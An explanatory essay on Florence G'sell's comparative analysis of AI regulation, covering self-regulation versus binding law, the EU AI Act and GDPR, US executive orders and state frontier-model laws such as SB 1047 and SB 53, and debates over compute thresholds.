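# Florence G'sell on AI Regulation in the European Union, the United States and China

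## G'sell's work and the three regulatory strategies they compare

Florence G'sell is a French professor of private law who compares how governments regulate digital technology. They direct the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies at Stanford University. G'sell studied at Sciences Po, earned a doctorate at the University of Paris I and is a member of the Paris Bar. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's profile *Florence G'sell*, their early research was on tort (the law of compensation for harm), judicial systems and comparative law. They later worked on online platforms, blockchain and digital sovereignty. G'sell is on leave from a professorship at the University of Lorraine and held the Digital Governance and Sovereignty Chair at Sciences Po from 2019 to 2025. *Florence G'sell*, a biography from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, also lists affiliations with the AI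 and Society Institute at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University.

The Stanford program dates from June 2023, when the university joined Georgetown and Sciences Po as a founding partner of Project Liberty's Institute, a consortium on technology and democracy founded by the entrepreneur Frank McCourt. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Joins International Initiative to Strengthen Democracy and Foster Responsible Technology* (2023) named G'sell as co-lead for the first year. The program, which the institute supports financially, studies how new technologies affect democratic government, the rule of law and inequality. Its first subjects were virtual reality, blockchain and generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request.

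Before generative AI, G'sell wrote about algorithms in court. *Automating court decisions* (September 2018) separates software that predicts how a person will behave from software that predicts how a judge will rule. About twenty US states already used risk scores in decisions on bail or parole. A judge may ignore the score, but G'sell thought the step from recommendation to decision was nearly imperceptible, because few people will contradict a machine that seems efficient. In Wisconsin, a defendant named Loomis was sentenced to six years after a program rated them high-risk, and could not contest the rating because nobody had disclosed the method; the court dismissed the complaint. Among programs that forecast rulings, one correctly predicted the outcome of 86.6% of nearly 800 insurance disputes, compared with 66.3% for London lawyers. G'sell expected parties to settle according to such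 forecasts, and thought law might drift toward a system of precedent at the expense of general rules that protect equality. *AI Judges* (2022), G'sell's chapter in a Cambridge handbook, foresees a gradual redistribution of tasks between people and machines, and in the abstract G'sell called full automation very unlikely. The short book *Justice numérique* (2021) surveys decision-support algorithms and the move of court procedures online.

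### The 2024 report

G'sell examined AI law as a whole in *Regulating Under Uncertainty: Governance Options for Generative AI*, published in summer 2024. A second edition, covering the law as of September 2024, soon replaced the first. The work began with students in a policy practicum in spring 2023. The framework is G'sell's, but other contributors then did much of the country research: Jiaying Jiang and two colleagues covered China, Chris Suhler and Ashok Ayyar covered the United States, and Zeke Gillman covered seven countries, including the United Kingdom and Canada. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*, the report is 460 pages long and took a year.

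The book first covers the technology and its supply chain, then the risks and what companies do about them. It then turns to the law in each jurisdiction and ends with international texts. The July 2024 draft devotes about 100 pages to the EU, about 70 to the United States and fewer than 40 to China.

The title of G'sell's report, *Regulating under Uncertainty*, refers to the uncertainty legislators face. A government that acts early against every hypothetical risk may stifle the technology, but one that holds back may lose the chance to steer the industry away from foreseeable harms. Most of the people who understand the technology also work for the companies that a law would bind. In the July draft of the report, G'sell (2024) cites a count by Stanford's AI Index of 51 notable machine-learning models from industry in 2023, against 15 from universities. At a panel on the report in October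 2024, G'sell said the choice was between acting now and waiting for a scientific consensus, or at least for a sufficiently detailed assessment of the risks. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) argues, in wording kept in the second edition, that governments "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information", because by then it may be too late to keep development away from unacceptable risks.

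### Self-regulation, co-regulation and government regulation

The report places national policies on a continuum, with the laissez-faire approach of the United States at one end and China's command-and-control regulation, in which the state sets binding rules and punishes breaches, at the other. The EU is in between. The draft's opening chapter details the three strategies behind the continuum.

Under self-regulation, companies follow rules they write themselves, and no public body enforces them. The premise is that developers are best placed to see the risks and have an interest in dealing with them. G'sell's example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023 to advance safety research and identify best practices. Nothing the forum produces is binding. G'sell also includes promises that companies make at a government's request, such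 as those leading US developers made to the White House in 2023, and suggests calling these "encouraged self-regulation".

Self-regulation has advantages. The people who write the rules know the technology and can revise the rules as quickly as the models change, and the industry bears the cost of enforcement. Later laws can also borrow from the industry's standards. But no outsider verifies compliance, so an ethics policy may be little more than publicity, and companies racing to build better models are tempted to put performance ahead of safety. Watchdogs cannot easily check compliance themselves, because developers have become more secretive, partly out of concern for safety and partly to protect themselves from competitors and lawsuits. G'sell concludes that an independent authority must, at a minimum, inspect what companies do. This is a large concession, because a scheme with a public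 inspector is already close to co-regulation.

Co-regulation means that public authorities and companies write or apply standards together. A statute may require companies to join an industry body, or a regulator may make an industry's own rules mandatory by approving them. Officials and companies may also draft a code jointly, as the European Commission did in 2016 with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube on illegal hate speech. Organisations in different EU countries regularly monitor how the companies apply that code. G'sell's main example for AI is the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which a developer may follow to show that it complies with the law.

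These schemes are attractive because they combine industry's technical knowledge with the regulator's concern for the public and some means of oversight. They also risk regulatory capture, in which industry uses its greater knowledge to shape the standards to suit itself. The faster the technology moves, the larger that advantage becomes. G'sell adds that most such schemes still produce no rules that are mandatory in practice.

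This makes the boundary between co-regulation and self-regulation rather thin. The draft counts as co-regulation the guidance on generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which a working group of more than 2,500 members contributed. Companies are free to disregard that guidance, just as they can break their promises to the White House, which G'sell counts as self-regulation. The distinction reflects who took part in writing the standard, but it is a poor guide to whether a company has to obey it.

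Traditional government regulation is binding law with someone to enforce it. G'sell's clearest example is China, whose laws restrict how far companies can set their own standards. G'sell thinks binding law is probably far more effective than self-regulation at preventing harm. Binding law applies to every company, and an agency can compel developers to hand over information they would otherwise keep to themselves.

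The chapter gives more space to the objections to legislation than to its advantages. Legislators often lack technical knowledge and have to get it from the industry, so capture is a risk here too. Heavy compliance costs favour large companies over small ones. Statutes can also go out of date. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which dates from 2016, fits generative AI badly, and this creates legal uncertainty for everyone who builds or uses the technology. The agency that enforces the law needs experts as much as the legislature does. G'sell is interested in a remedy from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to give internal data to researchers vetted by national regulators. A similar rule for AI would let independent researchers examine models with full access in a secure setting. G'sell cautioned that nobody yet knew whether the rule for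 platforms would work.

G'sell notes that few governments follow only one strategy. The EU's AI Act, for example, is a binding statute that leaves much to codes of practice. In the draft's conclusions, G'sell chooses the United Kingdom rather than the United States as the best example of laissez-faire, because US federal agencies had by then taken on a larger role. A label such as "self-regulation" therefore describes a country's leaning in mid-2024, which a change of government or a single statute can reverse.

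### Choices within a law

A government that chooses to legislate must first decide whether the law will impose general principles regardless of risk, which is how G'sell interprets the Chinese rules, or adjust its requirements to the level of risk, as the EU does. The AI Act combines the two approaches, classifying uses of AI by risk while also requiring certain principles, such as human oversight.

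Choosing between regulating the technology and regulating its uses is harder. Rules on the technology put duties on developers, on the assumption that the danger lies in the model. Such rules need precise technical definitions, and G'sell criticizes the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks and be built into many products, as broad and vague. Rules on uses put duties on the businesses and people who apply the technology, and legislators have to guess what they will do with it.

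A state can let developers release models without any oversight, ask them to assess themselves, or make them obtain a licence from an agency first. The AI Act relies on self-assessment. Some US lawmakers had proposed licences, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did in his 2023 Senate testimony. G'sell leaves open whether models that anyone can download, or the most capable models, need separate rules. Lawmakers must also decide whether the developer, the business that deploys the model, or the user is liable when something goes wrong.

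For enforcement, a government can create an AI agency or give the task to existing authorities. Either option requires money, specialist staff, penalties large enough to matter to a rich company, and detailed technical specifications for audits and safety tests. The draft expresses little optimism about any of this. It cites a paper by Neel Guha and colleagues, who found that each of four popular proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) can miss the harm it targets or involve unacknowledged trade-offs between goals.

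### The five conclusions

From the survey as a whole G'sell draws five conclusions, which the Stanford Cyber Policy Center repeats for the second edition:

1. Laws for single sectors can adapt step by step, but the reach of general-purpose models is so uncertain that regulating the technology itself is particularly important.
2. Developers must be open about how they build their models, and both they and outside parties must test the models rigorously before deployment.
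3. Enforcement will matter at least as much as legislation. Governments will have to hire AI specialists and keep explaining how existing rules apply to new cases.
4. A few private companies control the data, chips and computing power that the most advanced models require. Massive public investment may be necessary if anyone else is to build such models.
5. Open models could bring more competition than social media or search engines ever had. Once a model is out, though, neither its developer nor a government can do much about misuse.

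Some of G'sell's recommendations are more definite than others. She clearly demands outside testing before deployment, which self-regulation alone could not guarantee. On open models, G'sell asks governments to address both the risks and the benefits but does not say which should prevail.

International agreements do little to fill the gaps. According to the draft, their principles are very broad and mostly non-binding; even the Council of Europe's AI treaty of May 2024, the first binding agreement, gives countries wide latitude in how they regulate private companies.

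### Can rules prevent harms that nobody foresees?

Bronwyn Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, published in October 2024 by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, bears directly on G'sell's case, though it was not a reply to it. Howell (2024) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Risk management presumes that somebody can list the possible outcomes and prepare for them. It suited older software, which engineers built for precision. Generative models are adaptive and endlessly varied, and people use them in poorly understood social systems, so the outcomes are unknown in advance and no risk-management rule can prevent them. AEI's *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors* similarly criticizes the US executive order on AI for never mentioning uncertainty and the EU's text for mentioning only legal uncertainty.

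Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and therefore argues that the law should make rules for specific uses and focus on redress after harm occurs. Howell sees insurance as a promising way to do this.

G'sell and Howell agree that nobody can predict what general-purpose models will do, but they draw opposite conclusions. G'sell thinks the law should regulate the model itself, because a list of uses will always be incomplete. Howell would rather deal with uses as they appear and pay for the damage, arguing that the information risk management needs is not available beforehand. G'sell's warning against delay does not answer this argument, since Howell is not asking governments to wait for better information.

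Requiring tests is a better answer. A good test can reveal a dangerous capability before release, and a rule can then handle it as an ordinary risk. But testers look for what they can imagine. If a harm emerges only after millions of people have used a model in ways nobody tried in a laboratory, Howell's objection still applies, and continuing enforcement is the only response in G'sell's framework.

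Redress also has a limit, because some harms are too large to compensate. An insurer can compensate the victim of a faulty medical chatbot, but no policy would cover the existential risks that G'sell gives as a reason for not waiting. The two positions are easier to combine for smaller harms. Liability is already among the options G'sell presents to legislators, and a state can require tests before release and still make someone pay for harms the tests missed.

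## The European Union: the AI Act and the older laws around it

The EU has made testing before release a legal duty for developers of the most capable AI models. The duty is part of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. G'sell discusses the Act at greater length than any other law and reads it as two overlapping layers of rules. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered only the uses of AI and did not explicitly address generative models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, negotiators added rules for the models themselves.

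### Rules for uses and rules for models

The first layer sorts AI systems into four levels of risk according to their intended use:

- The Act bans a few practices outright, among them social scoring and software that infers people's emotions at school or at work.
- High-risk systems, which include those for hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, must meet detailed requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.
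- Chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content carry duties of disclosure.
- Everything else, such as spam filters, carries no new duties.

Companies mostly assess their own high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that markets the system under its own name, checks it against the requirements, attaches a CE mark and enters it in a public database. Only biometric systems and products that already needed an outside inspection, such as some medical devices, need an independent assessor.

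This classification does not work for a model with many uses, because nobody can say in advance how people will use it. During the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for such models, while the European Parliament wanted the same rules for all of them. The compromise has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and fully open models need only the copyright policy and the summary.

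The stricter tier covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Open models are not exempt from this tier. Providers must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and evaluate it, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. They may run the tests themselves, so even in this tier the Act does not require the outside testing that G'sell recommends.

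The Act presumes systemic risk once the training of a model has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In mid-2024 only the newest models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, appeared to be above that threshold. Some scholars wanted to lower it to 10^24, France wanted to raise it, and the Commission has the power to change it. G'sell objects that the amount of computing does not necessarily show how dangerous a model is. The Act allows for this by letting a provider argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and by letting the Commission designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach. But each designation requires a decision about a particular model, which can happen only after somebody has noticed it.

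### How the duties add up for one chatbot

G'sell illustrates the overlap with a chatbot used in a field such as education and built on GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Suppose a software company builds one that grades exams, and a state school buys it.

OpenAI is responsible for the duties on the model, from summarizing the training data to testing. The software company must make sure students know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark generated text in a form that other software can detect. Because the Act lists grading exams as a high-risk use, the company must also manage risks, check its data, keep logs and design the program so that a teacher can overrule it. The school, as a public body, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the program. A student seriously harmed by a grade can ask what part the software played in it. A feature that read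 students' emotions from their faces would be illegal.

A chatbot that only answered questions about term dates would be subject to few requirements beyond disclosure. Because the requirements depend largely on a system's purpose, they can fall on people who do not expect them. A school that uses an ordinary chatbot to grade exams, for example, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. G'sell worries that small companies that adapt other developers' models would similarly have to manage risks from data and design choices they had no part in.

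### Codes of practice

Many of the duties on models are broad. interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains that specific rules would have been obsolete before they took effect, but vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The EU traditionally supplies the detail through technical standards. Until those exist, a provider of a general-purpose model can cite its adherence to a code of practice as evidence of compliance. A provider that rejects the code has to demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means. The Commission can also approve a code and make it generally valid across the EU, or write common rules itself if the code proves inadequate.

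G'sell counts this as co-regulation because companies, authorities, academics and civil society draft the code together, and EU authorities then monitor how companies apply it. Unlike the American guidance on generative AI, the code is backed by binding law, because the duties in the AI Act apply to developers whether or not they sign the code.

The Commission planned to release the first code by 2 May 2025 but released it on 10 July. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) reports that the delay led to speculation about industry lobbying. Of the code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while the one on safety and security concerns only models with systemic risk (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

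The drafting of the code also offers some evidence on G'sell's fear of regulatory capture. *Regulating emerging technologies*, a study of the drafting, found that smaller firms wanted legal certainty, while larger and more influential developers often preferred uncertainty. This is plausible, since a company with a large legal department is better able to argue about what a vague rule means. It also suggests that capture may be hard to spot, because the evidence would be in the questions the code leaves unresolved.

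### Which risks the Act covers, and who enforces it

G'sell matches the risks of generative AI to the provisions that address them, and concludes that EU law as a whole deals with the vast majority. Some of the matches are:

| Risk | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Technical flaws | Requirements for high-risk systems; documentation and testing of models |
| False content | Disclosure that a chatbot is a machine; marking of generated content |
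| Disinformation | Risk assessments by large platforms under the Digital Services Act |
| Influence and dependence | Bans on manipulation and on inferring emotions at school or work |
| Privacy | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); information about training data |
| Copyright | Copyright policy; summary of training data |
| Environmental impact | Disclosure of energy consumption |

A provision that matches a problem may not solve it. Marking a false statement as machine-made shows readers where it came from but does not correct it. The ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm is likely, so it does not cover ordinary over-reliance on a chatbot.

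G'sell identifies several gaps in the AI Act, including duties on systemic risk that were still vague in 2024 because the Commission had yet to specify them. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act itself institutionalises uncertainty by making systemic risk a flexible legal category. The courts may narrow that category. The Act borrowed the term from the Digital Services Act, and the DSA Observatory reports that in *Amazon v Commission* (2025) the EU's judges interpreted it in that law as large-scale risk to society, rejecting analogies with financial regulation. Developers still cannot tell from this interpretation how much risk is too much.

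The energy rule is weak because the Act does not specify whether a developer must disclose the energy used to train the model or to run it, and a company that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. A more serious gap is that high-risk systems on the market before the duties apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A recruitment program sold before the deadline could therefore stay in use for years without meeting the requirements.

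G'sell also warns that the number of enforcers may complicate the Act's application. Each member state has to name at least two kinds of authority, and the EU adds an AI Office within the Commission, a board of national representatives, an advisory forum and a scientific panel. This is mainly a problem for the rules on uses, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, though it may delegate this to the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, inspect a model, including its source code, and restrict or recall it.

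### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. It mostly does not apply to providers of generative AI, because it covers services that transmit, store or host content that other people supply, whereas a chatbot produces its own. G'sell argues that, for the same reason, the maker of a chatbot cannot use the exemption that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Lea Katharina Kumkar's chapter in von Ungern-Sternberg (2023), *Content Regulation in the European Union*, supports this reading. A platform keeps its protection only while it handles content neutrally, and a service that writes the content is not handling it neutrally.

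G'sell thinks a chatbot does not count as a search engine, because its main function is to generate new material rather than to guide users to websites. That argument becomes weaker as chatbots do more searching.

The law does apply to generative AI indirectly, through the platforms that use it. In March 2024 the Commission asked eight services, including Google Search, TikTok and X, how they were handling false output, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. If a large platform builds a general-purpose model into its service, the AI Act presumes that the platform's existing risk management is enough, unless significant new risks emerge.

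G'sell would like AI to have a rule like Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to data. The AI Act does not include one. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous one, but these experts serve the regulator. Under Article 40, researchers can ask for whatever data they need to assess systemic risks, and may therefore find harms that neither the company nor the Commission thought to look for.

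In *The Digital Services Act (DSA)*, G'sell (2023) called the law innovative and necessary but expected difficulties with its provisions on systemic risk, its enforcement and its adaptation to new technologies. A year later the EU adopted the AI Act, whose strictest tier also uses the concept of systemic risk.

### The GDPR and laws that age quickly

In *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, G'sell (2025) asks what happens when technology overtakes a broad statute. The example is again the GDPR, and G'sell examines three of its requirements.

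First, developers need a legal basis for using personal data, and they cannot realistically get consent from the millions of people whose data they scrape from the web. They can instead claim a "legitimate interest", but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice refused to let Meta rely on that for behavioural advertising, which cast doubt on its use for AI. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted it for AI under three conditions. The developer must have a legitimate aim, must have no reasonable way to achieve it with less personal data, and must show that people's rights do not outweigh it. Meta then announced that it would train models on public posts by adults in the EU, and privacy advocates objected at once.

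The GDPR's accuracy requirement is even harder to meet. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase false personal data, but a language model generates its answers from probabilities, and no developer can check them all in advance. In one case, ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that its only option was to block all personal data about that person, which it considered an unjustified restriction on freedom of expression. In Norway, a man complained that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of murdering two of his children. The Board has suggested treating training data and output differently, because the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide facts, but it maintains that the accuracy principle still applies.

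People also have a right to have their data erased. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that a trained model contains no personal data, because its internal numbers do not correspond to information about anyone identifiable. The Board disagreed that December, saying that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the risk of anyone extracting those data, deliberately or by accident, is negligible. Otherwise, a developer asked to erase someone's data may have to retrain the model without them or try "machine unlearning", techniques for removing the influence of particular data. Both require the developer to find the data first, and nobody knows whether unlearning would satisfy the law.

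G'sell concludes that broad statutes built on general principles may quickly become unworkable, and that uniform rules may have to give way to more concrete and adaptable standards. Meanwhile, national regulators act separately. Italy's has restricted ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, each time only within Italy. G'sell considers the AI Act more pragmatic because of its expert panel and advisory forum, but doubts that such bodies can solve the problem alone. She leaves open whether legislators should keep writing broad laws, what courts should do, and whether soft law or self-regulation would suit complex technologies better.

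The law's age may not explain all of these difficulties. A data protection law passed last year with the same rights to correction and erasure would face them too, because those rights conflict with the way developers build models. One can conclude either that the law is out of date or that the products are unlawful.

The old statute has also changed what companies do. In the 2024 draft, G'sell recounts that OpenAI adopted new measures and restored ChatGPT in Italy about a month after the regulator's order, and that it introduced an age check for Italian users. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 because Ireland's regulator wanted more information. G'sell also describes a December 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as an automated decision when it plays a determining role, even if a bank has the final say. The court relied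 on existing law, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI model that ranks job applicants.

### The Brussels effect

In 2024 G'sell expected the AI Act to set standards well beyond Europe. The Act binds any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based, and covers foreign systems if people in the EU use their output. G'sell thought developers were unlikely to train a model for Europe alone to meet copyright rules, and that it would be difficult to watermark content only for Europeans. She expected companies to find it cheaper to follow the European rules everywhere. This spread of EU rules abroad through the choices of global companies is called the Brussels effect.

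G'sell weakens the copyright example elsewhere in the same draft. EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owners have opted out. A recital, or explanatory passage, in the AI Act extends this rule to models trained anywhere in the world. But G'sell argues that a recital cannot extend copyright law that far, and that the opt-out should govern only training with some connection to EU territory. If she is right, a developer that avoids such a connection has less reason to change its methods.

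G'sell had changed their mind by the time of their interview in Renaissance Numérique's *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (June 2026). They said the Brussels effect would not materialise for the AI Act as it had for the GDPR, because Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had singled out the Act and Donald Trump was doing everything in his power to dismantle European regulation. They were more worried about the EU's own retreat, and said that postponing the high-risk rules and reforming the GDPR for fear of Trump's reaction sent "a very contradictory signal". Their September 2025 article had called substantive reform of the GDPR unlikely in the near future but had also described the law as ill-suited to AI, so their objection to changing it is a little odd. They seem to object to the motive. G'sell still defends the AI Act because they think one European law is better than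 27 national ones, an argument that doesn't depend on other countries copying the Act.

They seem to have given the interview around the turn of the year, before the retreat became law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, describes the amendment that enacted it. The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Although the amendment delayed these duties, it also banned apps that produce fake nude images. If the exemption for existing systems moves with the new dates, all systems sold in the extra months will also be exempt.

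The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as scheduled. The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

G'sell's pessimism is therefore more justified for the rules on uses than for the rules on models. A company can more easily keep a recruitment tool off the European market, or sell a different version there, than train a second frontier model. Draghi's report and Trump's hostility do not reduce the cost of training one. Political pressure could still weaken enforcement, and a developer can write the documents the EU requires without changing the model it sells elsewhere. Models released before August 2025 have until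 August 2027 to comply.

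## The United States: voluntary commitments, state laws and liability

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. In spring 2024 Congress had about 20 AI bills before it, and G'sell thought none of them was close to passing. The Biden administration relied instead on what G'sell calls "encouraged self-regulation". It collected promises from companies but had no way of checking them. It also had a federal agency write voluntary standards, and otherwise trusted companies to protect their reputations.

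### Promises, an executive order and voluntary standards

Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, and eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined them in September. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models for misuse before release, to share information about dangerous abilities with governments and each other, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, so GPT-4 was exempt. Critics called the commitments vague and pointed out that the leading companies were already doing most of what they had promised. G'sell thinks the commitments still had some force, because journalists and campaigners notice when a company breaks its word.

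Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, was more ambitious. It gave more than 50 federal bodies about 150 tasks, most of them reports and guidelines. But an executive order is an instruction from the president to the rest of the executive branch. It cannot by itself make law for private companies, and it cannot bind independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

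The exception rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president broad power over industry for national security. Biden used it to require developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected them, and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. The order did not stop a developer from releasing a model that had done badly in the tests.

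The voluntary standards came from NIST. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 advises organisations on how to identify, measure and manage risks, and a draft supplement of April 2024 sorts the risks of generative AI into 12 groups. Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic draw on the framework. Voluntary standards can later gain legal effect. Under a Colorado law of 2024, a company that finds and fixes a violation has a defence if it also follows NIST's framework or a similar one.

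"Encouraged self-regulation" describes US policy on AI better than it describes federal law as a whole. By mid-2024 the FTC had ordered companies to delete algorithms in five cases. The latest involved the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system for identifying shoplifters had produced thousands of false matches. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must give customers the specific reasons for refusing credit, even when they use a complicated algorithm. These rules are as binding as those in the AI Act, but they affect a model only when someone uses it in a field that an agency already regulates.

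### The states and California's SB 1047

The states began by regulating deepfakes. By July 2024, 29 had laws on sexual deepfakes and 18 had laws on deepfakes in elections. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects every person's voice against unauthorised imitation and lets victims sue those who knowingly distribute tools made mainly for such imitation.

Colorado went further in May 2024 with a law that borrows the AI Act's category of high-risk systems. Anyone who develops or uses AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care must take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. People who receive an unfavorable decision can ask for an explanation and, where feasible, a human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, which was due to take effect in 2026. Connecticut nearly passed a similar law, but its governor threatened to veto the bill, saying it was premature and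 a matter for the federal government.

Neither of these laws was about the most capable models as such. California's SB 1047 was, and in the second edition of the report G'sell called it perhaps the most significant American proposal. G'sell, Gillman and Ayyar (2024) later compared it with the European law in *California's SB1047 vs EU AI Act*. The main differences are already visible in G'sell's July draft, which describes the bill before its final amendments:

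| | SB 1047 | AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the largest models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What triggers the duties | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Before release | Safety protocol, cybersecurity, a shutdown switch and tests for hazardous capabilities | Evaluation, reduction of risks and security |
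| Who enforces | California's attorney general, in the version that passed | The European Commission |

The bill was more specific than the AI Act about the harm it was meant to prevent. It defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks, or to do as much damage autonomously while injuring people or property. Some duties applied before training began. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), the final version set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. EU fines depend on the company's turnover, so they can be far larger for a rich company with a cheap model.

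The draft is fairly critical of the bill. The bill had no general exemption for open models, so developers could have been held responsible for what others did with models they no longer controlled. G'sell also relays the objection that a law aimed at models rather than uses could suppress good uses because of what a model might someday do. That objection is hard to reconcile with the report's conclusion that regulating the technology is particularly important, and it could also be made against the AI Act's rules on models. Different contributors researched the American and European law, which may explain the inconsistency.

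Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *A Conversation*, 2024). *Regulating the Future* (2024), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, quotes him as saying that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". G'sell makes the same argument for acting early. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, suggests that the outcomes in California and the EU differed because California saw no immediate disadvantage in doing nothing, whereas delay might have left the EU's single market with a different AI law in each country.

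A month after the veto, the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, joined G'sell at Stanford for a panel on the report. According to The Stanford Daily's *Leaders in policy and tech call for balanced AI regulation* (2024), Wiener said Congress had made no significant progress on technology regulation in more than 25 years, apart from forcing the sale of TikTok. Janel Thamkul, a lawyer at Anthropic, called for transparency but warned against caution that would hold back useful products.

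### What a compute threshold catches

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European one, though the July draft calls it "slightly above". A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is three times over the European threshold, so the AI Act presumes systemic risk and applies its stricter duties. Because the same model is below the American threshold, its developer would have had no duty to report it under Biden's order, and SB 1047 would not have covered it.

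Biden's officials seem to have chosen the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4 itself just below it. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan considers better algorithms the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

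According to Kaplan, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier. Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter, a developer could match a 10^26 model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations. A second improvement of that size would reduce this to about 6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold too. Regulators also depend on developers to report how much computing they used, because outsiders can only estimate it. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been too high.

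G'sell's objection to compute thresholds is stronger now than it was in 2024, and the Commission's power to designate smaller models matters more. Legislators still like these thresholds because they are simple to state and spare small developers. California used 10^26 again in its next law, SB 53.

### Fifty laws or one

The draft warned that the next president could rescind Biden's order, and Donald Trump did. In the interview with Renaissance Numérique, G'sell said that Trump's main concern was to prevent the states from passing their own laws. A bill in Congress would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. When that failed, Trump issued an executive order with the same aim. G'sell thought the order raised serious constitutional issues, since a president cannot in principle stop states from legislating, and expected the dispute to end up in court.

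Congress can preempt state law, making federal law the only law in a field, which industry usually prefers, or it can set a minimum and let the states go further. An earlier federal privacy bill failed over this choice when members from states such as California refused to let it override their stronger laws. G'sell took a new privacy bill in April 2024 as a sign that Congress had overcome this disagreement, but that bill did not pass either.

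Trump's order has not stopped the states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counted nearly 1,200 state bills and 150 enacted laws by July 2026, and found that there was still no federal approach. Three of the laws concern frontier developers:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 15 days. The law firm Freshfields notes that the limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to Freshfields' *Compliance in a global AI market*, and only the attorney general can seek them.
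- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state has already opened registration.
- **Illinois's SB 315**, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds an independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains that the audits will be annual and begin in 2028.

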